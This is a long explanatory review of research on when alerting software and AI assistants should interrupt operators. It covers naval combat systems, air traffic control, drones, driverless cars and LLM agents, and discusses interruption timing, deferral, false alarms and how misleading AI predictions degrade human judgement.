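The design of the alert system added to the operators' work. McFarlane and Latorella (2002) compare it to an email program that is always open, except that the software controlled the order in which operators could handle messages. A window listed only the top three alerts. When a buzzer announced a new alert, the operator pressed a button and got whichever alert was at the top of the queue, which was not always the new one. The map showed nothing about an alert until the operator opened it.

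Operators therefore had to interrupt their work to find out whether an alert was worth the interruption. McFarlane and Latorella warn that operators under great stress might stop using the alert system altogether and miss urgent alerts as well as trivial ones.

Based on figures from the exercise, informational alerts would have taken up 23 to 47 seconds of every minute, and alerts that required action 16 to 31 seconds. This suggests that moving the informational alerts elsewhere would have cut the load by about 60% without delaying any alert that required action.

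### Four ways to interrupt a rescue

The Navy's redesign grew out of an experiment that McFarlane (2002) describes in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*. Thirty-six people, mostly students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times, and players lost anyone they missed. In each four-and-a-half-minute run, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small puzzles about colours and shapes interrupted the game. Each puzzle covered the whole game, which kept running underneath.

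In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared as soon as it was due. In the negotiated version, each puzzle flashed up for 0.15 seconds and the player chose when to open it. In the scheduled version, waiting puzzles appeared every 25 seconds. The mediated version estimated workload by counting the diplomats in the air. With one or none, puzzles appeared immediately, but with four or more, up to six could wait.

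| Aim | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most diplomats | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Answer puzzles promptly | Immediate | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Leave few puzzles unanswered | Immediate, mediated | Negotiated, scheduled |
| Give few wrong answers | Any except immediate | Immediate |
| Switch tasks least often | Scheduled | Immediate |

One player saved 80 of 118 diplomats without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

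Negotiation delayed the puzzles. In an earlier report of the experiment, *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane (1999) explains that players with this control put the puzzles off rather than taking more care over them.

The mediated version most resembles a system that defers alerts. Players gave fewer wrong answers than in the immediate version, but they did not save significantly more diplomats. One likely reason is that the software made them clear the whole queue before returning to the game, which replaced several short interruptions with one long one. It also gave no sign that puzzles were waiting, so players couldn't prepare. The experiment shows the weakness of one crude form of deferral, and a system that released one alert at a time might do better.

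Players used their control in different ways. Some seemed to keep track of the hidden game in their heads. They found a gap long enough for one puzzle, moved the stretcher-bearers to where they would be needed next, and came back in time. Others kept playing until there was a lull, then answered every waiting puzzle without knowing who was jumping while they did so. Seventeen of the 36 players preferred negotiation, but five ranked it last.

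McFarlane calls the resulting design advice tentative. The instructions gave the game and the puzzles equal importance, and losing one diplomat did not affect the others. On a warship, one alert may matter far more than another, and misidentifying one aircraft can change what the whole crew does next.

### A visible queue on Aegis

McFarlane later led the development of Human Alerting and Interruption Logistics (HAIL), a new alert system for Aegis, at the defence company Lockheed Martin. McFarlane and Berger, in *The HSI Implications of a New Naval Combat System Alerting Technology*, describe its main changes:

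- Messages about the status of equipment go to a separate display.
- Operators can see all the other alerts in a list, and pointing at one highlights the aircraft or ship on the map.
- Five buttons replace the single review button, so operators can choose which alert to handle first.
- When an operator marks an alert as completed, the software returns the map to its earlier settings, such as its scale.

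The last change provides the kind of cue that, under the memory-for-goals model, people need to resume a task. It restores the operator's view of the map but doesn't highlight what has changed in the meantime.

In 2004, the developers tested HAIL with 22 experienced naval operators, but technical problems left usable data from only 20. Each operator completed one 35-minute scenario with the old system and another with HAIL, on a realistic replica of the Aegis console showing about 250 radar contacts. After a warm-up, each scenario had 15 minutes of low stress and 15 of high stress, including a surge of 10 to 15 seconds in which a new alert arrived every second.

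During the surge, operators got to alerts faster with HAIL, although McFarlane and Berger don't report by how much. Situation awareness scores did not differ significantly between the two systems, but the operators felt their awareness was better with HAIL.

With 20 people, the test could easily have missed a small improvement. But the operators' ratings suggest another explanation. When they compared the two systems on 25 points, HAIL's biggest advantage was in recognising important alerts, and its advantage in awareness of anything other than alerts ranked 22nd. HAIL may have made the alerts much clearer and the rest of the battle only slightly clearer, if at all. If so, the operators' confidence is a potential hazard, because people who feel well informed have less reason to check.

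An unusually high share of the test's alerts required action, about 70% compared with about 10% in the 1996 exercise. Moving status messages to another display therefore saved less work than it might at sea. The test provided little evidence about whether operators would keep looking at that display when it was full. In Honeywell's experiment with the Communications Scheduler, participants ignored the messages that the software had diverted to text.

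The Naval Research Laboratory, where McFarlane did the early research, credits HAIL with a much more impressive 25 to 85% increase in operators' ability to perform effectively when alerts are frequent. It does not explain what it measured or how, and nothing in McFarlane and Berger's results corresponds to the figure, so the figure is not useful evidence. The laboratory also quotes a comparison of HAIL to a secretary who knows when to interrupt a manager, but HAIL mostly leaves that judgement to the operator.

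### Chat messages and missiles in flight

Giving operators control over interruptions works only if they put the right task first. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, found that many operators did not. The experiment simulated control of the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. The 42 Navy participants had to monitor missiles and retarget them when the situation changed, while also receiving questions in a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time.

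The experimenters told participants repeatedly that chat was their least important task. Many still answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting problem.

Cummings classed participants as fixated on chat if they were still answering messages ten seconds after learning that a missile needed a new target. These participants performed worse overall, but the correlation was modest (−0.29), so fixation accounted for about 9% of the variation in performance. Cummings noticed the pattern during the experiment and calls the analysis exploratory. The reported p value of 0.008 implies about 80 observations, presumably because each person did more than one session, and two sessions by the same person are not independent evidence. The correlation also doesn't show whether the fixation or the poor performance came first, since participants who were struggling with the missiles may have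 turned to chat because it was easier.

Both groups could choose when to handle interruptions, but McFarlane's players waited too long and Cummings's participants responded too soon. The tasks may explain the difference, because a question from a superior is hard to ignore and quick to answer, while retargeting a missile is difficult. A design that relies on operators to set their own priorities needs testing with the messages they will receive in practice.

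Software could hold chat messages until the operator has finished retargeting. Cummings thinks this could help, but gives an example of how it could go wrong. Suppose two ships discuss minor weapon faults, and the software hides the conversation from a controller on a third ship because it seems irrelevant. If the third ship's system then fails, the controller has to hand over its weapons to one of the other two without knowing about their faults.

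Delaying that conversation would have seemed harmless at the time. One way to limit the risk is to hold back the sound and the flashing window but leave the messages where the controller can read them. The controller can then pick up background information in a quiet moment, and the software can alert them if the conversation becomes important.

### Returning to a team of drones

Some interruptions can't wait, so another approach is to help people recover from them. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007), 12 people commanded a simulated team of drones protecting a convoy. Three times during the mission, someone knocked on the door and the commander had to leave the room to work on a puzzle for a minute while the mission continued.

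Half the participants had a timeline that marked important events, such as the loss of a drone. Selecting an event showed its location on the map. The right decision was obvious after one interruption, and all 12 participants made it. After another, they had to choose between several reasonable options.

| After the interruption with the harder decision | With the timeline | Without it |
|---|---|---|
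| Average time to first action, military participants | 36 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Average time to first action, other participants | 17 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Participants who made the best decision | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

These data are too limited to show whether the timeline helped. The 36-second average comes from two people, and the difference in decisions was not statistically significant. The researchers also had to discard the results on recovery from the third interruption, partly because of technical problems. The convoy did about equally well with or without the timeline.

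The slow responses still matter for design. The researchers designed the scenario to give commanders about 20 seconds after returning to stop the convoy and send another drone. A commander who spent 36 seconds catching up would have been too late, however good the decision. Before interrupting someone, a system should therefore allow for the time they will need to understand what they missed, as well as the length of the interruption.

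### When a drone should ask for help

As one person supervises more drones, their requests for help compete for attention. Honeywell, the company behind the Communications Scheduler, has patented a way of choosing between them. Whitlow and Nelson (2019), in *Method and system for determining whether, when, and how an unmanned agent*, start with four questions:

- Is there enough time for the person to respond?
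- Can the person do the task?
- Would the person's answer be worth more than the drone's default solution?
- Would the mission fail without the person's help?

If the software requests help, it selects an alert based on how critical the mission is, how busy the operator is and whether the mission can wait. It estimates how busy the operator is from their workload, the importance of their current task and the likely effect of an interruption.

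| Mission | Operator | Can the mission wait? | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less critical | Available or busy | Yes or no | Amber |
| Critical | Available | Yes or no | Amber |
| Critical | Busy | Yes | Red, then immediate if the operator doesn't respond by a deadline |
| Critical | Busy | No | Immediate |

The table follows the patent's legal claims. In one passage of the patent's description, an available operator gets the immediate alert instead. This is probably a mistake, because in another passage that operator gets an amber alert.

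The red alert resembles bounded deferral, except that the operator can see the request from the start. Busy operators get the stronger alerts, which makes sense because they are less likely to notice a weak one. But the amber alert has no deadline. An operator who seems available but is looking elsewhere could miss a request about a critical mission, and the scheme as described would never make the request more noticeable.

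The first set of questions also gives a drone no reason to consult the operator if it can complete its mission without help, even if the operator knows something that would make them cancel the mission. The software has to estimate the value of the operator's answer in advance, and it will underestimate it whenever the operator has information the software lacks. The patent describes a method but reports no trials, so it is not evidence that the method works.

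The Navy had considered similar ideas much earlier. In *Human-Computer Interaction for Alert Warning and Attention Allocation Systems*, Obermayer and Nugent describe guidelines for a new console on ships with a planned crew of 95, almost 80% fewer than on older destroyers. They propose five levels of alert, from a small icon on a tab to a window that blocks all other work until the operator deals with it. Operators could put off the less urgent alerts, but the software would raise the urgency of any they left too long.

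The blocking window ensures that the operator sees the alert, but a second threat could appear while it is open. Obermayer and Nugent acknowledge that nobody had tested the designs extensively. In later work for the Canadian navy, *A Non-Intrusive Alert System for Maritime Anomalies*, Matthews, Bruyn Martin and colleagues (2009) found no unified approach to designing alerts that leave the main task undisturbed. They showed four designs to seven naval experts, whose feedback suggested making high-priority alerts more intrusive.

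All of these schemes work better if the software can detect what the operator is doing. In *Building the Combat Information Center of the Future*, Reggia and Jessee (2020) write that the computers in Navy combat centres could not detect an operator's mental state, and suggest using eye trackers and other sensors. The system would then, for example, alert an operator who was looking in the wrong place and had not noticed a new hostile aircraft.

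This may be a safer first use for such sensors than deferring alerts. An eye tracker that wrongly shows the operator has missed the aircraft causes a nuisance alert, whereas a workload sensor that wrongly shows they are too busy for an alert may keep them from learning about the aircraft in time.

### Alerts that could stop a mistaken attack

In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. Some reported that it was descending towards the ship, while the ship's own data showed it was climbing.

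An alert about that contradiction would have had to interrupt people who were preparing to fire. A system that deferred alerts when workload was high might have held it back, because the crew was extremely busy.

The usual argument for waiting until a task ends doesn't apply when the alert is about that task. An alert about a second conflict is still useful after a controller has finished listening to a readback, and it is less disruptive then. But a warning about a missile's target may be useless once the crew has fired, so a system that waits for the end of the task may give it too late.

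Software can also miscalculate interruption cost by always treating a delay in firing as harmful. Delaying the crew normally counts as harm because a real attacker may be approaching, but if the target is an airliner, the alert is meant to delay the crew. Software with this error would be least likely to interrupt when an interruption could save the most lives.

Even a short delay in alerting the crew is hard to justify, because they control when to fire. Suppose the software predicts that they will fire in 30 seconds, and they need 10 seconds to check a doubt about the target. If that prediction is right, the alert can wait up to 20 seconds. But if they are ready to fire after 15 seconds, an alert held for 10 seconds leaves them only five. The software can't guarantee a safe waiting time unless it can also delay the launch.

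Designers could, for example, let the system block a launch until the crew acknowledge its doubt. This would prevent them from firing without knowing about the doubt, but it would delay their response to a real threat. An enemy who learned which signals triggered the block could also imitate them. The decision should weigh possible deaths on the ship against possible deaths on an airliner, and the balance depends on how often the system's doubts are justified.

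If a person has to approve each attack, the software can include any uncertainty about the target in the approval request. The operator is already looking at the request, so the warning adds little interruption and needs no separate timing. If the software delays the warning until later, the operator approves the attack without information that could have changed their decision, which makes the approval a much weaker safeguard.

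Operators can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk missile in flight, which gives them more time to correct a mistake. A warning about the target can help until the missile can no longer change course, whereas with earlier Tomahawks it was useless after launch. The extra time helps only if the warning stands out, and in Cummings's simulation the same chat window carried orders, questions and routine status reports.

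HAIL's status display, like Honeywell's diverted texts, can hold a message that becomes urgent later. A fault in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might reasonably stay there for most of the day. But if the crew are about to fire at an aircraft the equipment has failed to identify, they need to know about the fault immediately.

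## AI assistants and agents that choose when to speak

A routine equipment fault can become urgent, for example when a warship's crew are about to fire. Ordinary alerting software can detect this only if a designer anticipated the connection. A language model could detect it by processing the fault report together with the crew's latest orders. It could also merge several messages into one, reword them for the person on duty, or send a question instead of an alert.

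Each of these abilities can also do harm. A merged message can bury its most urgent part, and a question takes more attention than a statement because the operator must work out an answer. The model's estimate of urgency may also be wrong, and its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule. There is little direct evidence on this, but related results are discouraging. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, describe Sidecar, an assistant for people waiting for an AI agent to finish a job. They first had a language model predict how long each wait would last, but dropped the forecasts because they were too inaccurate and tended to overestimate the wait. A controller's assistant with the same bias would overestimate the time left before a conflict and hold its alert too long. AdaptiveCoPilot's language model had trouble even with the simpler task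 of choosing the form of a pilot's guidance.

### When to ask and when to keep looking

AI agents often interrupt people because they lack a piece of information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models this mathematically, using the example of a manager with several agents, each arranging a purchase. One agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which the manager never stated. In each period, it can search old orders for the answer or do other work, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and keep working while it waits. The manager is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

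The best policy is the one with the lowest expected total of four costs:

- delay (w), for every period in which the purchase is unfinished
- searching (c), for every search
- interrupting (κ), for every question sent
- answering (η), for every question the manager answers

The model separates interrupting from answering because an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the information itself. The manager has then lost some concentration but doesn't have to spend time answering.

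Every failed search makes it less likely that the information is in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain it and, if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next has a 4% chance.

If the agent has no other work left, the best policy comes down to two limits on failed searches. One determines when the agent asks, and the other when it stops searching while it waits for a reply. A waiting agent should search again, in any period when the manager is unavailable, if

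q × (η + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds and a is the chance that the manager is available in a given period. A successful search saves the cost of an answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. If w and η are 1, c is 0.1 and a is 0.5, a waiting agent should stop after five failures. The number of searches it should make before asking depends on the interruption cost.

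| Interruption cost (κ) | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask its manager sooner, because searching takes time away from that work, while the manager can answer as the agent carries on. In one example, giving the agent one unit of other work raised the chance that the manager had to answer from 50% to 75%, although the agent followed the best policy in both cases. In another, letting agents withdraw their questions caused the same rise but slightly lowered the total cost, from 3.60 to 3.55. An agent that asks more often is therefore not necessarily worse at deciding when to ask.

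### One question delays the answers to others

While the manager answers one agent, the others have to wait. Suppose the manager is always available and has up to three purchases to deal with. Delaying purchase A costs 4 units per period, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the missing information with one search. Delaying purchase B costs 1 unit per period, and a search has a 10% chance of success. Delaying purchase C costs 0.5 units per period, but only the manager has the missing information.

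| Unfinished purchases | Expected cost if the manager answers A first | Expected cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only purchases A and B, the manager should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C, the least urgent purchase, is added, it is better to start with B, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free for C. Scoring each task's priority separately therefore cannot always produce the best order.

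The researchers estimate the extra delay cost that each pair of tasks incurs by sharing one person. If both agents have finished their other work and only the manager can answer them, this extra cost is the smaller of their two delay costs multiplied by the average wait for the manager. For example, if the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, the average wait is 2 and the extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2 units. The software adds up the extra costs for all pairs and picks the action with the lowest estimated total. The researchers compared this method with simpler ones on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks.

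| Policy | Average cost above the best possible | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Count the delay to other agents | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Count only each agent's own costs | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from having each agent weigh its own costs properly. Counting the delay to other agents matters more as their number grows, saving an average of 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

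The researchers also had language models carry out the purchases, with a script in place of the manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, accounting for the delay to others saved 11.2% on average. But there were only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them (standard deviation 27.2%). The language models made no mistakes, so the experiment tested the scheduling and provides little evidence of how well such models judge what they need to ask.

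This model assigns the same interruption cost whether a controller is idle or halfway through a readback, and its agents send questions before they know whether the person is available. It can therefore be used to decide whether to ask and in what order the person should answer, but not to hold a question for a better moment. Its delay cost also rises steadily, with no deadline. Relying on a search that fails one time in four is a sensible gamble for purchase A, but would not be for a conflict that must be resolved within a minute.

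### Why counting questions is not enough

A simpler way to protect people's attention is to limit how many questions an agent may ask. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, call this limit an interruption budget and argue that it should be used with a second measure. Suppose two customer-service agents each ask one question. One asks the customer to confirm their only order, while the other proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Both questions count equally against the budget, although the first was pointless.

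The "user-attention cost" is one unit per question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking. A question is worth asking if the agent needs the answer, can't find it in the conversation or with its tools, and can get it from the user. A language model scores each question on these points.

To check the measure, two annotators compared pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring in 75% of the answers that picked one. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. Question length predicted their choices little better than chance, so pointless questions seem to have mattered much more than long ones. But the annotators were reading transcripts, not being interrupted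 themselves. The measure also ignores timing, so it treats a question at a breakpoint the same as one in the middle of a difficult step.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per session and scored 49.4 out of 100.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
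|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, these limits kept 86 to 94% of the score. Those percentages overstate how well the limits worked, because the figures imply that agents would have scored about 35 points without asking anything. Relative to that baseline, a limit of one question lost half of what asking could add. Telling the agents to ask sparingly, without a limit, cut the attention cost by only 16%.

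The models varied in how well they used their questions. On telecoms tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Asking too few questions can also be the bigger problem. In a shopping task, even agents with no limit found out only 31% of what customers wanted but hadn't said.

The researchers also tried a rule much like the expected-cost rule. It compared the estimated information from each question with a threshold for asking, so it depended on the accuracy of those estimates. In a follow-up with three models, all limited to the same number of questions, the models chose less valuable questions with the rule than without it, and earned 4.6 fewer points at the same attention cost.

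Checking each question against a record of the customer's earlier answers reduced the demand on the customer's attention by another 13%, mostly by removing questions that weren't worth asking. However, in the shopping task the check sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated options listed on a product page as choices the customer had already made. A controller's assistant could make a similar mistake by assuming the controller has seen a conflict because it is visible on the screen.

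A fixed limit on questions would be dangerous in a control room. Once an agent in this study reached its limit, the system refused further questions and the agent continued without the answers. The agent might choose the wrong pair of shoes as a result, but an air traffic controller's assistant could act on the wrong altitude. Zhang and colleagues exempted exchanges that the rules required, such as identity checks. Safety alerts and questions about safety would need the same exemption.

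### Silence in a driverless car

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) compared speaking immediately with waiting and with saying nothing. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated driverless car. One version of the car announced every event immediately. The selective version announced some events immediately and others 20 seconds later, and stayed silent about the rest. The researchers had fixed these choices in advance, so the experiment did not test software that makes them itself. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7.

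| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Usefulness, immediate version | Usefulness, selective version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.71 | 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.85 | 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 5.88 | 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 3.98 | 4.22 |
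| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 5.10 | 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.56 | 2.44 |

The average rating for interruption fell from 3.71 to 2.14 with the selective version, and trust stayed the same. Ratings of usefulness fell significantly only for events where the car stayed silent. Delaying messages by 20 seconds made them less disruptive without making them seem significantly less useful. However, each event had only one alternative treatment, so the experiment can't show whether a delay would also have worked for the pedestrian event.

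Some passengers disliked the silence because, as one said, it "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Controllers would have the same problem with an assistant that leaves out what it expects them to know, because its silence could also mean that it has missed something. Hamid and colleagues suggest a brief acknowledgement, with the details later. In a control room, a small mark beside the aircraft on the screen could provide this acknowledgement without adding another sound.

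The passengers had no role in driving the car, and a late message did them no harm. The study also measured opinions rather than performance. It is therefore better evidence about how people interpret silence than about whether a delay is safe.

### Waiting until someone stops concentrating

Gomasta, Chhaglani and colleagues (2026), in *ErgoAssist*, tested a system that detects slouching with a motion sensor on the head and estimates mental load in real time with an EEG headband. It holds posture alerts while the wearer is concentrating, but gives one anyway after 30 seconds of continuous bad posture, a simple form of bounded deferral.

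Thirteen people did three minutes of arithmetic with this system and three minutes with one that gave an alert after about three seconds of bad posture. This system gave 23 alerts in total, compared with 125 from the other, and the average arithmetic score was 41.3 with this system and 33.2 with the other. Twelve of the 13 scored higher with this system.

These effects are large, but better timing may not have caused them. Each alert came with a stretching video, and two people got 18 alerts in three minutes with the simpler system, which must have left them little time for arithmetic. A system that gave equally few alerts at random moments might have worked as well. The EEG software was also trained to recognise rest using data from people sitting with their eyes closed, so it is unclear what it was detecting during a calculation.

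Gomasta and colleagues report that the share of alerts after which people corrected their posture rose from an average of 62% to 100%. The 100% is based on only 11 alerts to four people. Among the five people in this analysis, corrections fell from 27 to 11 because there were fewer alerts.

This trade is probably worth making for posture alerts, because muscle fatigue takes minutes to build up and waiting 30 seconds does almost no harm. But the same wait would use up half the time the controller has to deal with the second conflict.

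### How much an alert must spell out

A long spoken alert can delay the next one. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people can manage with shorter alerts. They asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers describing four simulated drones. In each 17-second scene, three or four of the numbers became critical, and participants had to click on them. A briefing beforehand covered either 75% or 30% of the problems.

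One group's assistant announced each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. Once it used up its speaking time, it could only beep. The other group's assistant adapted its alerts to what the briefing had covered. If the participant could probably work out which drone had the problem, the assistant said only "battery low" and used the time saved to mention another problem. This assistant used a probabilistic model of the listener, not a language model.

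| Measure | Full alerts | Adapted alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Problems caught after a 75% briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Problems caught after a 30% briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Late problems caught | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The difference after the fuller briefing was not statistically significant. The biggest gain was in problems that arose late in a scene, because the assistant that gave full alerts had run out of speaking time and announced none of them.

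The shortened alerts lasted 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 for the full ones. People took longer to work out what the shortened alerts meant, but still responded about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert. They found a correct problem after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones, so shortened alerts failed more than twice as often. The 95.3% figure also overstates their success, because if an alert applied to two problems, finding either one counted. Participants found both only 70% of the time.

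The two assistants differed in their wording, in which problems they mentioned and in when they mentioned them, so the experiment can't show how much the shorter alerts helped. A designer might get much of the benefit by keeping the full wording and announcing the problems that the briefing left out before any others.

The researchers gave the adaptive assistant an exact record of each participant's briefing, which no real assistant would have. A controller's assistant would have to guess what the controller knows and still remembers. If it guessed wrong, a shortened alert could send the controller to the wrong aircraft, which may be worse than a slow alert. Even in the experiment, people who caught more problems did not have a significantly more accurate picture of the scene afterwards. That matters in a control room because a controller has to brief the colleague who takes over.

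### Routine messages and urgent ones

These methods are easiest to apply to messages that can wait. A controller's assistant could look up a missing flight detail, ask the controller only if it couldn't find the answer, and leave less important messages in a panel to be read between calls. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents, who wanted this kind of help, which they could use when they chose and otherwise ignore.

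A quiet panel still takes attention. In a test of Sidecar, 16 people spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs, down from 35%, but reported a higher mental workload. Part of the extra effort went into working out how the suggestions related to their main task.

For urgent alerts, a cautious design would use fixed rules to set the latest time each alert could be delivered, and let the language model deliver it earlier but never later. The controller would then hear about a conflict in time even if the model underrated it. The model could still cause nuisance alerts by overrating routine messages, so designers would have to limit how often it could bring alerts forward. The fixed rules would also need to work without waiting for the model. Sidecar typically took about 1.5 seconds to produce text, which is fine for a suggestion but a large part of the last few seconds before a collision.

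Several assistants in one control room would need a shared scheduler, because each would otherwise interrupt the operator without accounting for interruptions from the others. But a fault in that scheduler could hold back every alert, so warnings should probably bypass it.

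## Measuring false alarms, late alerts and the safety of waiting

Every system that delays or blocks alerts, from a takeoff inhibit to a language model with a quiet panel, relies on the claim that some alerts can wait without anyone coming to harm. That claim is hard to test because real dangers are rare, and a trial can run for months without one case in which waiting would have mattered. The rarity of real dangers also means that many alerts are false alarms.

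### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

Suppose software checks pairs of aircraft for conflicts a million times, and 1 check in 10,000 involves a real danger. That makes 100 dangers and 999,900 safe checks. If the software detects 95% of the dangers, it raises 95 true alerts. If it also raises an alert in 1% of the safe checks, it produces 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 alerts are true.

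Such an alert is still informative, because it raises the probability of danger from 0.01% to almost 1%. But an operator who hears it would be right to think that probably nothing is wrong.

Better detection would hardly raise the share of true alerts, which would reach only 0.99% even if the software caught all 100 dangers. The share depends mainly on how often the software raises an alert when the situation is safe.

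| Safe checks that trigger a false alarm | False alarms per million checks | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90.5% |

With the same data, designers can usually reduce false alarms only by making the software less sensitive, which makes it miss more dangers. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic alerts, concludes that a higher false-alarm rate can be justified because systems that miss dangers appear to be harmful. A setting with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the pilot's other task. This result does not justify the system in the example, which has about 2,000 false alarms for every miss.

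### Whether false alarms make operators slow or dismissive

Psychologists use the term "cry wolf" effect for what happens when frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. They also distinguish compliance (acting when an alert sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when no alert sounds). In theory, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed dangers mainly reduce reliance.

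The best field evidence on controllers is fairly reassuring. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts in US en-route control. Of these alerts, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not act on, but the study found no evidence that controllers were ignoring true alerts or responding to them late. Often they had changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and also found no link between false alerts and loss of separation.

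With only five facilities to compare, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also couldn't detect a slowing that affected all five equally. Controllers who spot conflicts for themselves don't depend much on the alert, so their trust in it is rarely tested. But when conflicts were difficult to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system and complied with it less. A cry wolf effect would do the most damage in these cases, because the alert may be the controller's first sign of trouble.

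Some control rooms have much worse alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts from West African upper airspace, about one a day over eleven months, and judged 313 of them false. The researchers suggest that frequent false alerts with the same sound as other alarms might lead controllers to disregard them all. That is plausible, but a count of false alerts can't show how controllers respond to a true one, and two true alerts were too few to measure this. The US result is therefore a poor guide to a system in which nearly every alert is false.

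### The future cost of a needless interruption

The expected-cost rule includes only the immediate disruption from an alert. If false alarms also make an operator slower to act on later alerts, the rule underestimates the harm of each false alarm.

Suppose one false alarm makes the controller half a second slower to handle each of the next four real conflicts, and each second of delay costs 2 units, as in the earlier example. The future cost of the false alarm is 0.5 × 4 × 2 = 4 units. If an alert has a 10% chance of being false, this adds an expected cost of just 0.4 units to an interruption cost of 30.

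The future cost matters most for doubtful alerts when the operator is free. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being true and would tell an idle controller about a conflict 20 seconds sooner. Its expected benefit is 0.01 × 2 × 20 = 0.4 units. The simple model assigns no cost to interrupting an idle controller, so the system would send the alert. If the model also included the future cost of 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 units, the system would stay silent. A deferral system that ignored future costs would hold its least reliable alerts for quiet moments, and the controller would learn that alerts in quiet moments are usually worthless.

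This reasoning suits minor alerts, but a 1% chance of a collision justifies many false alarms. Wickens and colleagues found no slowing at false-alarm rates of around 45%, so designers should measure how false alarms affect operators' later responses in their own control room before using that effect as a reason to withhold alerts.

Holding alerts back can also create more work for operators later. If they know that the system may be holding an alert when it is quiet, they have to keep checking for problems themselves, which the alerts should have spared them.

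### How people perform when the software is wrong

A system that defers an alert in effect predicts that the alert can wait. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how wrong AI predictions affect people's judgement.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases. Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither. Good performance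 meant high concern for the emergencies and low concern for the other patients.

Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other patients, and a larger fall means participants were more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies. Performance fell even in some cases that people handled easily without AI.

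Participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, even when they were shown the evidence. The notes often gave reason to doubt a wrong prediction, but the prediction appeared as a solid red bar that, in Rayo's words, "swept everything else away".

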